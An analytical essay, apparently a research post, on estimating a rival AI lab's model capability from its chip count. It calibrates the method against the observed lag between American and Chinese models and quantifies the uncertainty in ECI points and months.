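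Even at this rate, a rival that used longer thinking to make up for a tenfold smaller training run would need 100 to 300 times as many tokens on every task. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many tasks it has, because a lab trains a model once but runs inference for every task.

Suppose a rival trains with $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP instead of $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ and uses 10 million tokens per task instead of 100,000. If both models have 100 billion active parameters, the extra inference uses up the saving in FLOP after about 120 million tasks. Measured in chip time, the saving is gone after only about 18 million tasks, because generating tokens uses a much smaller share of the chips' peak speed than training does. A company serving the public would reach that number quickly, but a military laboratory with a few thousand hard problems never would, so it might sensibly choose the smaller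 training run.

Better training also reduces the inference a model needs. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The exchange rate therefore compares different levels of effort within a single model, and doesn't imply that a stronger model needs more inference.

### Dividing chips between copies and effort

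A rival's best model thus has a range of capabilities, and its chips determine how much of that range it can afford to use. Take the rival with one million H100-equivalents again, and suppose it uses half of them to run a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 5% utilisation, they generate

$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.05}{2 \times 10^{11}} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{8}\ \text{tokens per second}$$

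If each copy writes 50 tokens per second, the rival can run 2.5 million copies at once, producing about 11 trillion tokens a day. It can use them on many quick tasks or fewer thorough ones. The table uses $\rho = 0.4$ and calculates cost at OpenAI's price for Astra, $50 per million output tokens.

| Tokens per task | Tasks per day | Time for one copy | Cost at Astra's price | Capability (ECI points) |
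|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 108 million | 33 minutes | $5 | 0 (reference) |
| 1 million | 11 million | 5.6 hours | $50 | +4 |
| 10 million | 1.1 million | 2.3 days | $500 | +7 |

The last row is probably too optimistic, since it doesn't account for diminishing returns. If the rival needs every answer within half an hour, it has to use the extra tokens for parallel attempts. With ten attempts per task, it could work on 250,000 tasks at a time instead of 2.5 million.

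A second rival with the same model but a tenth of the chips could run only 250,000 copies. To complete 11 million tasks a day, it would have to cut the tokens for each task from a million to 100,000, which would lower its results by about 4 points. A rival with a seventh of the chips, as in the comparison between China and the United States, would lose about 3 points this way, on top of the 8 or so it would lose from smaller training runs. Benchmark scores don't reflect the loss from using fewer tokens, because testers normally give both sides' models as many as they need.

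The second rival would lose almost nothing on its most important problems, because five thousand tasks a day at 10 million tokens each would take about 5% of its output. An analyst worried about a single dangerous achievement, such as finding a serious flaw in widely used software, should assume that a rival with few chips can run its best model at full effort. The number of chips matters much more if the concern is millions of automated workers or researchers.

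## Checking the estimate against the observed gap between American and Chinese models

An estimate of a secret model's capability can't be checked without testing the model, but an analyst can check the method on American and Chinese labs, whose released models anyone can test. If the lag predicted from their compute ratio is much longer than the lag testers observe, either Chinese labs are more efficient or one of the inputs is wrong.

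### The compute ratio

Most estimates of the national ratio fall between seven and ten. Dan Wang puts it at seven in Freedom Frequency. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View put it at almost eight in early 2026, up from three in 2023 (published in Chinese by Huxiu as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本*, 2026). Parrack uses nine, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses ten.

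Some of the spread comes from how analysts treat rented chips. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) gives an estimate that Chinese companies can use about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. Suppose America owns 16 million H100-equivalents and China owns 2 million, a ratio of 8. If Chinese companies rent another million from American owners, the two sides are using 15 million and 3 million, and the ratio drops to 5.

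The ratio between individual labs can be quite different from the national one. Parrack's figure for a leading lab on each side is only about 3.5. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run, which also suggests the ratio per run is smaller than the national one.

But there are reasons to expect the opposite. Azhar and Petrovic point out that five labs dominate training compute in the United States, while many more companies in China train their own models and share a smaller pool. China's sites may be smaller too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The central estimate for Kimi K3's pre-training, $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, is about a twelfth of the middle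 of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, which came out well over a year earlier.

Chip ratios also leave out utilisation, the share of a chip's peak performance that a training run achieves. If Chinese training runs reach 25% and American ones 35%, a chip ratio of 8 becomes a FLOP ratio of about 11.

### The lag

Analysts usually quote a backward-looking lag, the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one today. Epoch AI's measurement is the longest-running, and its average since 2023 is seven months. Azhar and Petrovic cite estimates of eight months from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and three to six months from DeepSeek itself.

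Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the related gap between models that anyone can download and closed ones. Since the strongest open models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, this is roughly a comparison of Chinese and American models. But it leaves out Chinese models that aren't open, and ByteDance, which has more compute than its Chinese competitors, shares much less than they do.

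scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured the lag of a single model, Kimi K3, just after its release in July 2026. On the ECI, K3 fell between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models gave 6.1 months. This used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3. Epoch AI's later score of 157 would make the lag somewhat shorter.

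| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, ECI | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Open and closed models, ECI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese and American models, CAISI | Cited in May 2026 | 8 months |
| Chinese and American models, DeepSeek | Cited in May 2026 | 3–6 months |
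| Kimi K3, ECI | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |

The last two rows describe the same model in the same week. K3 is strong at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index and are popular targets for reinforcement learning. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2-Pro, which was seven months old.

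Developers' choice of benchmarks can make the gap disappear. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. As scaling01 noted, 24 of the 35 results were for vision or agent tasks. None covered long texts or cybersecurity, and there was little serious mathematics.

Unreleased models also make the measured lag too short. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch on 7 April. If American labs typically hold finished models for six weeks longer than Chinese labs do, a five-month lag between releases means a lag of about six and a half months between finished models. Some Chinese labs also hold models back, so an analyst should add only the difference between the two delays.

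### Why a 2.7% gap can be a seven-month lag

The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%. This percentage has almost no meaning, though it suggests near-parity. It matches the scores on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview scored 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score.

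Arena scores work like chess ratings, so only differences between them matter. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the percentage gap would become 8.4% without any model getting better or worse. A lead of 39 points means users prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time.

To turn the 39 points into a lag, an analyst needs to know how fast the leader's score rises. Fortune (2026) gives GPT-4 a score of just over 1,300 in May 2023. America's best score therefore rose by about 200 points in 34 months, or 70 a year. At that rate, 39 points amounts to a lag of between six and seven months, about the same as Epoch AI's average. The conversion is crude because Arena recalculates its scores and progress has not been steady, but it shows that the two figures don't conflict.

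The gap really has narrowed on Arena. In May 2023, the best Chinese model scored under 1,000, more than 300 points behind GPT-4.

Percentages on ordinary benchmarks mislead for a different reason. Scores flatten out near 100%, so a lead that separates 50% from 73% on a hard benchmark would separate 95% from 98% on an easy one. As all models' scores approach 100%, the percentage gap shrinks even if the follower is as far behind as ever.

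### The lag that equal efficiency predicts

The link between compute and lag follows from the definition of effective compute. It is a simple derivation rather than a published result. Suppose the leader has $R$ times the follower's training compute, and the leader's effective compute grows $G$-fold each year. $L$ years ago, the leader's effective compute was smaller than today's by a factor of $G^L$. If both sides are equally efficient, the follower's is smaller by a factor of $R$. The follower therefore matches the leader's old model when $G^L = R$, which gives

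$$L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

This calculation of the lag needs only $R$ and $G$, whereas the first rough one needed the slope $k$ from old Llama models. $G$ has its own problems, though.

$G$ is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly improvement in methods. If compute grows fivefold a year, $G$ is 15 when methods improve threefold and 50 when they improve tenfold. Epoch AI's long-run figure for compute growth, a little over fourfold, combined with a sixfold improvement in methods, gives a $G$ of about 25. Using fourfold compute growth instead of fivefold in the threefold and tenfold cases adds less than a month to most of the predicted lags.

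Current growth is harder to estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that training compute has kept rising, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as parameters and training time for several of their largest models. OpenAI's two largest known pre-training runs suggest slower growth than Epoch AI's long-run figure. The middle of the compute range for GPT-6 Astra is about four times that for GPT-4.5, and the models came out a year and a half apart, so compute grew only 2.5× a year, excluding reinforcement learning. If methods improve sixfold a year, $G$ would be back at 15.

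| Compute ratio $R$ | Lag at $G = 15$ | Lag at $G = 25$ | Lag at $G = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 8 | 9 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 9 months | 7 months |

If both sides train equally efficiently, a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of less than a year. Most lags that testers have measured are within a few months of these predictions.

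The formula gives the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The time the follower needs to match the leader's current best model depends instead on the follower's own growth. Suppose the follower has an eighth of the leader's effective compute. If the leader's effective compute grows 25-fold a year, the backward-looking lag is just under eight months. If the follower's grows 15-fold a year, it needs about nine months to reach the leader's current level. By extending China's trend line, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch, with a 90% interval of 8.7 to 14.4 months. This is about twice K3's backward-looking lag, mostly because Mythos was so far ahead of earlier American models.

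### Working back from the lag to efficiency

An analyst who has measured the lag can solve for efficiency instead. If $r$ is the efficiency of Chinese labs relative to American ones at the same date, then

$$r = \frac{R}{G^{L}}$$

| Compute ratio | Observed lag | $r$ at $G = 15$ | $r$ at $G = 25$ | $r$ at $G = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 7 months | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
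| 3.5 | 4 months | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3.5 | 7 months | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

At a compute ratio of 10, a seven-month lag implies that Chinese labs are either twice as efficient as American ones or no more efficient, depending on the growth rate $G$. At Parrack's lab-to-lab ratio of 3.5, the same lag would imply that they are less efficient. The compute ratio therefore affects the result more than the growth rate does, and it determines which country's labs appear more efficient.

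The ratio between training runs is the right one to use in principle, but outsiders know least about it. If the American runs that competed with Kimi K3 used 12 times its compute, as GPT-4.5 may have done, K3's lag of about five months would imply, assuming $G = 25$, that Moonshot was three times as efficient as the American labs. If they used 3.5 times as much, the two sides would be about equally efficient.

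The length of the lag also affects $r$. At $G = 25$, each extra month of lag reduces $r$ by about a quarter, so $r$ is 2.2 times as high with a four-month lag as with a seven-month lag.

A lag can also be short because the frontier is advancing quickly. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open models in early 2026 corresponds to 8 ECI points, so the frontier was then gaining about 24 points a year instead of its usual 14. Using the slope from the Llama models, 8 points is roughly a 7-fold difference in effective compute. With a compute ratio of 8, $r$ is 1.1. Using the four-month lag and $G = 25$ instead gives 2.7, which is too high because that growth rate is too low for such a fast period. When the leader has just sped up, the gap in points is more reliable than the gap in months.

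The change since 2023 may be better evidence of Chinese efficiency gains than the current level. If the compute ratio rose from 3 to 8, the lag should have grown from about four months to about eight at $G = 25$, but Epoch AI's average lag over the period is seven months, and the Arena gap shrank. If the lag stayed at seven months throughout, Chinese labs' relative efficiency rose by a factor of 2.7, from about 0.5 to 1.2. Part of this rise is probably an artefact, because frontier progress was slower before 2024, so a given compute gap would have meant a longer lag. Chinese labs could also have become more efficient by copying American methods or training on American models' outputs.

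Copying between labs is another reason to expect $r$ to stay near 1. The observed lags don't support the AI Futures Project's view that any remaining gap in methods probably favours the United States. For a leading Chinese lab, an $r$ between 1 and 2 fits most of the evidence, but anything from 0.5 to 4 remains possible.

### The claim that Chinese labs get four to seven times more from their chips

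Azhar and Petrovic visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs and concluded that Chinese labs get 4 to 7 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as a simple scaling law would predict. Taken at face value, that advantage is much larger than the lag implies.

Their comparison starts from the compute gap. At the end of 2025, China had about as much compute as the United States had two years earlier. About half of it served users, so they estimate that the amount left for training matched what American labs had in mid-2023, two and a half years earlier. A simple scaling law would therefore put Chinese models at least two years behind, but CAISI measured the gap at about eight months.

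These inputs are enough to reproduce the range, although Azhar and Petrovic may have calculated it differently:

1. An eightfold gap that amounts to two years means that American compute grew about 2.8× a year.
2. Chinese labs have made up the difference between the expected lag and the observed eight months. That is 16 months if the expected lag is two years, and 22 months if it is two and a half.
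3. At 2.8× a year, American compute grew 4-fold in 16 months and almost 7-fold in 22.

The main problem is the baseline, which Azhar and Petrovic say treats training efficiency as roughly constant. A Chinese lab that matches an eight-month-old American model should need less compute than the American lab did, because methods everywhere improved during those eight months. The calculation wrongly attributes that general improvement to Chinese labs.

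Removing it shrinks the claim considerably:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Improvement over eight months | The claimed 4× becomes | The claimed 7× becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1× | 1.9× | 3.4× |
| 6× | 3.3× | 1.2× | 2.1× |
| 10× | 4.6× | 0.9× | 1.5× |

The upper end is also weak because it sets aside half of China's compute for serving users but compares the rest with American compute in 2023, when American labs used little of theirs for that purpose. American labs now serve users on a large scale too, as OpenAI's spending shows. If both sides use half their chips to serve users, the ratio of training compute is still 8, and only the "4×" column applies.

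With a compute ratio of 8, Chinese labs would be at least four times as efficient as American labs at the same date only if their models trailed by no more than about three months, the shortest lag in DeepSeek's own range. K3's lag of about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index is short enough, but its lag on the ECI is not. A fourfold advantage would also be more plausible if Chinese labs put a much smaller share of their chips into training than American labs do. That is possible, since Azhar and Petrovic estimate that China processed more than twice as many tokens as the main Western providers in February 2026.

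Some of their other evidence concerns the cost of running models, not training them. DeepSeek's method for compressing the attention memory shrank it by more than 93%, which mostly helps when the model is answering users. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 11 to 28 times as much per token as DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs were focused on model efficiency and lower costs, so a large advantage in serving users wouldn't be surprising, but it would be weak evidence about $r$.

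### A forecast of nine months

In November 2026, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. Under the new rule, a foreign data centre needs a licence to supply a Chinese company with more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to Huxiu. Existing arrangements have 90 days to comply. Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million lease for Nvidia B300s in Indonesia.

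Commentators expect the gap to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months.

According to the formula with $G = 25$, the lag would grow from seven months to nine, as in those forecasts, if Chinese labs lost about 40% of their effective compute relative to American labs. Growing from four and a half months to nine would require a 70% loss. In the earlier example, where Chinese companies rent a third of the chips they use, returning all the rented chips to American users would raise the ratio from 5 to 8 and add almost two months to the lag. The effect would probably be smaller now, because both countries' stocks have grown since the end of 2025 and a million rented chips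 is a smaller share. A nine-month lag is plausible if the lag was already around seven months, but losing rented chips alone is unlikely to double a lag of four or five.

The effect will also take time to appear. The grace period lasts until about February 2027, and a large training run takes months, so many Chinese models released in the first half of 2027 will have used chips rented under the old rules.

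## Putting the factors together: how wide the final estimate is

An analyst needs a reference model to turn the million-chip rival's training run into a capability score. Kimi K3 is a good choice because it is recent, Moonshot published its design, and Epoch AI scored it at 157. Suppose the rival releases its best model in December 2026, five months after K3, with methods and post-training as good as Moonshot's would be by then.

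The central run of $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP is about 14 times K3's estimated pre-training compute. Five months of better methods, at 4× a year, multiply that by another 1.8. (This uses the slower frontier rate, because the result puts the rival level with the best models.) At about 4 ECI points for each unit of natural logarithm, the estimate is

$$C \approx 157 + 4 \ln(14 \times 1.8) \approx 170$$

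Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162. If the best American models kept gaining 14 points a year, they would now score about 169, so under the central estimate the rival is roughly equal to the leaders.

### The error range

Errors that multiply are easiest to combine when written as powers of ten. A half-width of 0.5 means the true value has an 80% chance of being within a factor of $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2, of the central estimate.

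| Factor | 80% range | Half-width | Share of combined variance | Combined half-width if this one were halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips in the run | 3% to 30% | 0.5 | 27% | 0.85 |
| Utilisation | 25% to 45% | 0.13 | 2% | 0.95 |
| Duration | 60 to 150 days | 0.2 | 4% | 0.94 |
| Lab efficiency | a quarter to 4 times typical | 0.6 | 39% | 0.80 |
| Post-training | a third to 3 times typical | 0.5 | 27% | 0.85 |

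These half-widths are illustrative. The ranges for share, utilisation and duration come from the run calculation. The range for lab efficiency is the one suggested earlier for a well-resourced lab when there is no direct evidence about its methods.

The post-training figure has the weakest support. Reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, with estimates ranging from 1× to 100× depending on the benchmark. On a log scale, a rival that got half of the tenfold gain would trail a typical lab by a factor of 3.2, and one that got 1.5 times the gain would lead by the same factor.

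The MIT regression could justify a wider range for lab efficiency. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, training compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, while factors specific to a single model account for 47%. But most of those models are versions of 211 base models, many of which other developers had retrained. The dataset gives each version the training compute of its base model, so differences in post-training are counted in the model-specific share. Using the regression's full spread for lab efficiency and adding a separate allowance for post-training would therefore count some uncertainty twice. Widening the range for lab efficiency to between a tenth and ten times typical would raise the combined half-width only to 1.25.

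If the five errors are independent, the combined half-width is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.13^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.96$$

That is a factor of 9 in effective compute either way, or about 9 ECI points, so the estimate runs from 161 to 179. If all five errors ran in the same direction, the half-widths would add up to 1.93. The factor would then be 85, and the estimate would run from 152 to 188.

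The truth is probably somewhere in between. A government that mobilised its labs would raise both the share of chips in the run and the length of the run, and might also bring the best researchers together. But a lab that puts more chips into one run has fewer left for experiments, and very large runs tend to have lower utilisation. A correlation of 0.3 between every pair of errors would give a half-width of 1.33, or about 12 points.

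The reference model also adds errors, from K3's score, its unknown number of training tokens and the pace of progress since July. Including them raises the combined error from 0.96 to only about 1.05, because small independent errors add little to large ones. Using a two-year-old reference model would raise it to 1.7.

### The same error in months

Dividing the half-width by the yearly growth in effective compute, with both in powers of ten, converts it into time. The half-width of 0.96 equals 10 months either side of the estimate if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and 7 months if it grows 50-fold. If all the errors run in the same direction, these figures rise to 20 and 14 months.

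In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, so the error is about as large as the lag analysts want to estimate. If the calculation puts a rival seven months behind, the 80% range at 25-fold growth runs from about one month ahead to 15 months behind. A chip count alone therefore can't establish which of two well-resourced rivals has the better model.

The predicted gap between American and Chinese models was closer to the measurements than this range would suggest. One reason is that the prediction compared national averages, in which the quirks of single labs and runs partly cancel. Luck may also have helped, since the compute ratio between training runs is so uncertain.

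### Which factor to work on

Halving the uncertainty in lab efficiency narrows the final estimate most, from 0.96 to 0.80. Halving the uncertainty in either the share of chips or post-training narrows it to 0.85. Better estimates of utilisation or duration make almost no difference.

A better chip count makes even less difference to the width of the final estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign chipmakers at a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000, or a factor of about 1.2 either way. Smuggled chips are harder to count, but even a 30% error in the rival's total would widen the combined range by less than 1%.

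Knowing the exact number of FLOP in the rival's run would eliminate the errors in share, utilisation and duration, but the half-width would still be 0.78, or about 7 ECI points, because most of the uncertainty concerns how well the lab uses its compute. If an analyst instead halved the errors in share, lab efficiency and post-training, the half-width would fall to 0.52, which is about 5 points or four to five months.

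### How published attempts fared

In 2025, an Astral Codex Ten essay equated a tenfold American compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. Since then, testers have mostly measured lags of four to eight months. A tenfold advantage lasts one year if effective compute grows tenfold annually, and two years if it grows 3.2-fold. Training compute alone has been growing faster than 3.2-fold, so the two-year figure doesn't account for any gains from better training methods. Later evidence fits the essay's judgment that Chinese models were no more compute-efficient than American ones better than it fits the estimated lead.

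Lennart Heim made the opposite error in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, which forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025 despite China's much smaller stock of chips. The version published by RAND put the American share of compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, but noted that even American companies spent only a fraction of theirs on training frontier models. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and in October 2025 open models came within about three months of closed ones on the ECI. By the following spring, however, an American government test found the leading Chinese model eight months behind.

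Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, also from 2025, dealt mainly with chips. It cited reports that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips that year, and Epoch AI judged China's domestic supply insufficient for training at frontier scale. That judgement looks sound, but it would have been a poor guide to capability, because K3 later came within about five months of the frontier on far less compute.

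The AI Futures Project forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be making expensive, outdated chips in 2027 and 2028. It is too early to score that forecast or the narrow American lead in the group's scenario.

The step from chips to training compute can also be tested on OpenAI. With about 200,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, the central assumptions (10% of chips, 35% utilisation, 90 days) give $5.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-4.5, about a quarter of the middle of Epoch AI's range. With the 1.74 million OpenAI had at the end of 2025, they give $4.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, about half the estimate based on the number of chips in that run. So 10% may be too low for a lab's biggest efforts. But an outsider can't easily tell in advance which models those will be, and scaling up from the previous run would have given far too high a figure for GPT-5. The test is also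 weak, because all these figures are based on similar assumptions about utilisation.

### What the count bounds well

A chip count is much better evidence of how much AI work a rival can do than of how good its best model is. The million-chip rival's largest possible run is about $10^{28}$ FLOP, and better training methods would not raise that limit. Such a run would use 37 times as much compute as the central run and, at equal efficiency, would add 14 ECI points.

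The number of experiments a lab can run in parallel also depends on how many chips it has. If this rival used half its chips for research, it could run 50 experiments at once on 10,000 H100-equivalents each, while a rival with a tenth as many chips could run five.

The number of copies in use works the same way. Parrack estimates that the United States' nine-to-one compute advantage would let it deploy about nine times as many AI workers as China if both had equally good models. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment as China. Neither calculation needs a scaling law or an estimate of training methods, but both assume that the two sides' models need similar compute per task. A side that could do the same work with half as many active parameters could run twice as many copies.

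Halving a rival's chips halves the number of model copies it can run at a given effort, but lowers the capability of its best model by less than 3 points if its training run is also half as large.

### Released models and independent tests

A rival is at least as capable as any model it has released, and testers can estimate that minimum quickly. A day after K3's release, scaling01 used K3's result on the Artificial Analysis index to predict an ECI score of 158.3, with an 80% interval of 154.5 to 162.0. Epoch AI later scored K3 at 157. The interval extends less than 4 points either side of the prediction, which is less than half the error of the chip-based estimate.

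The rival's best secret model may be well above the floor. In scaling01's trend lines, Moonshot gains 13.8 ECI points a year, OpenAI 14.3, Z.ai 16.2 and Anthropic 25. Suppose the million-chip rival released a model four months ago that scored 162. Growth at those rates would put its best model now at 167 to 170, so a reasonable estimate might be 168 ± 4. Combining this with the chip-based estimate of 170 ± 9, weighted by precision, gives 168 ± 3.7, so the chip count adds almost nothing when good recent test results exist.

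The tests need to be independent of the developer. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it eight months behind American models. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, V4 scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. The six-month difference between the two assessments corresponds to about 7 ECI points, so relying on DeepSeek's figures would have introduced an error nearly as large as that of the whole chip-based estimate.

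The floor also varies with the ability being measured. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December overall, but matched the more recent Opus 4.6 from February on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models in this field, a worse result than its overall score might suggest. The gap can also change within a year. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured recent open models at four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on extended tasks.

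### Designs, speeds and prices

A published model design narrows the estimate of training compute. For K3, the number of active parameters is public and only the token count is missing, which leaves a half-width of about 0.25, compared with 0.55 for the chip-based calculation. Using the narrower estimate reduces the combined half-width from 0.96 to 0.82.

If a lab keeps its model's design secret, an outsider can try to infer the model's size from how fast it generates text. The chips have to read the active parameters from memory for every token. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If they generated 200 tokens per second for one user, they could read at most 135 billion bytes per token, which is enough for 135 billion active parameters at 8 bits each. But the outsider rarely knows how many chips are serving the model, and software that drafts several tokens at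 once can exceed this limit.

Epoch AI's analysis of serving speeds suggests that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Even a correct guess at a model's size therefore leaves its capability quite uncertain.

Prices are worse evidence of a model's size. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million input tokens for V4 Pro, more than twice OpenAI's price for GPT-5.4 mini, but its output price was lower, at $3.48 per million tokens against OpenAI's $4.50. V4 Pro would look like the larger model if we went by input prices and the smaller one if we went by output prices. On the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini.

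### If the rival stops publishing

Most of this extra evidence depends on the rival's willingness to share its models. In mid-2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the talks covered both proprietary and open-weight models, but that there was no timeline and new rules were not certain. The proposal also covered unreleased models, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026).

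If Chinese labs stopped publishing weights, foreign testers would lose control over the conditions of their tests. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. For mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Testers could still query a closed model through its developer's service, as they do with American ones. If China blocked foreign users too, outsiders could no longer get test results, serving speeds or prices.

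The last public score would remain useful for a while. But suppose the rival could have gained from 10 to 25 points in the following year. By the end of that year, an estimate based on the old score would have an error of about 8 points, nearly as large as that of the chip-based estimate. Combining the two estimates would reduce the error to about 6 points. The chip count is therefore most valuable when a rival has had no new public score for a long time.

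Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation. Monitoring that could distinguish one huge training run from many smaller jobs would help estimate the share of chips used for a single run, which would improve the final estimate far more than a more precise chip count. It would still leave the 7-point error from lab efficiency and post-training.

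### Best estimates and worst cases

A cautious analyst may take the upper end of every range: 30% of the chips, 45% utilisation, 150 days, a lab four times as efficient as usual and unusually good post-training. With the half-widths in the table, that gives a score of about 188.

Each of those inputs has a one in ten chance of being too low. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a log scale, the product has only about a one in 200 chance of being too low. To get a cautious figure, an analyst should combine the central estimates and the error ranges first and then choose a point in the combined range. The level with a one in ten chance of being too low is 179, and the level with a one in twenty chance is 181. An analyst who instead presents 188 as the top of a normal range overstates the rival's capability by 9 points, or about eight months of recent progress. Reports that pass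 through several offices are prone to this if each office adds its own margin.

The right level to choose depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a defender underestimates a rival, it may leave networks exposed to flaws that the rival's model can find. Overestimating a rival is also harmful, because labs that think they are losing have a reason to cut safety work and rush. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

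If each point of underestimation does four times as much harm as a point of overestimation, the planning figure with the lowest expected harm is about 176, which has an 80% chance of being high enough. If both mistakes are equally harmful, it is the central estimate of 170. Planning around 188 makes sense only if an underestimate is about 200 times as harmful, or if the analyst has good reason to think that all the errors are in the same direction.

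Some decisions barely depend on the estimate. Astral Codex Ten guessed that AI safety rules would add 1–2% to the cost of American training runs, reducing a tenfold lead in compute to about 9.8-fold. With the slope used here, that would shrink the capability lead by less than 0.1 ECI points, or about two days of progress.
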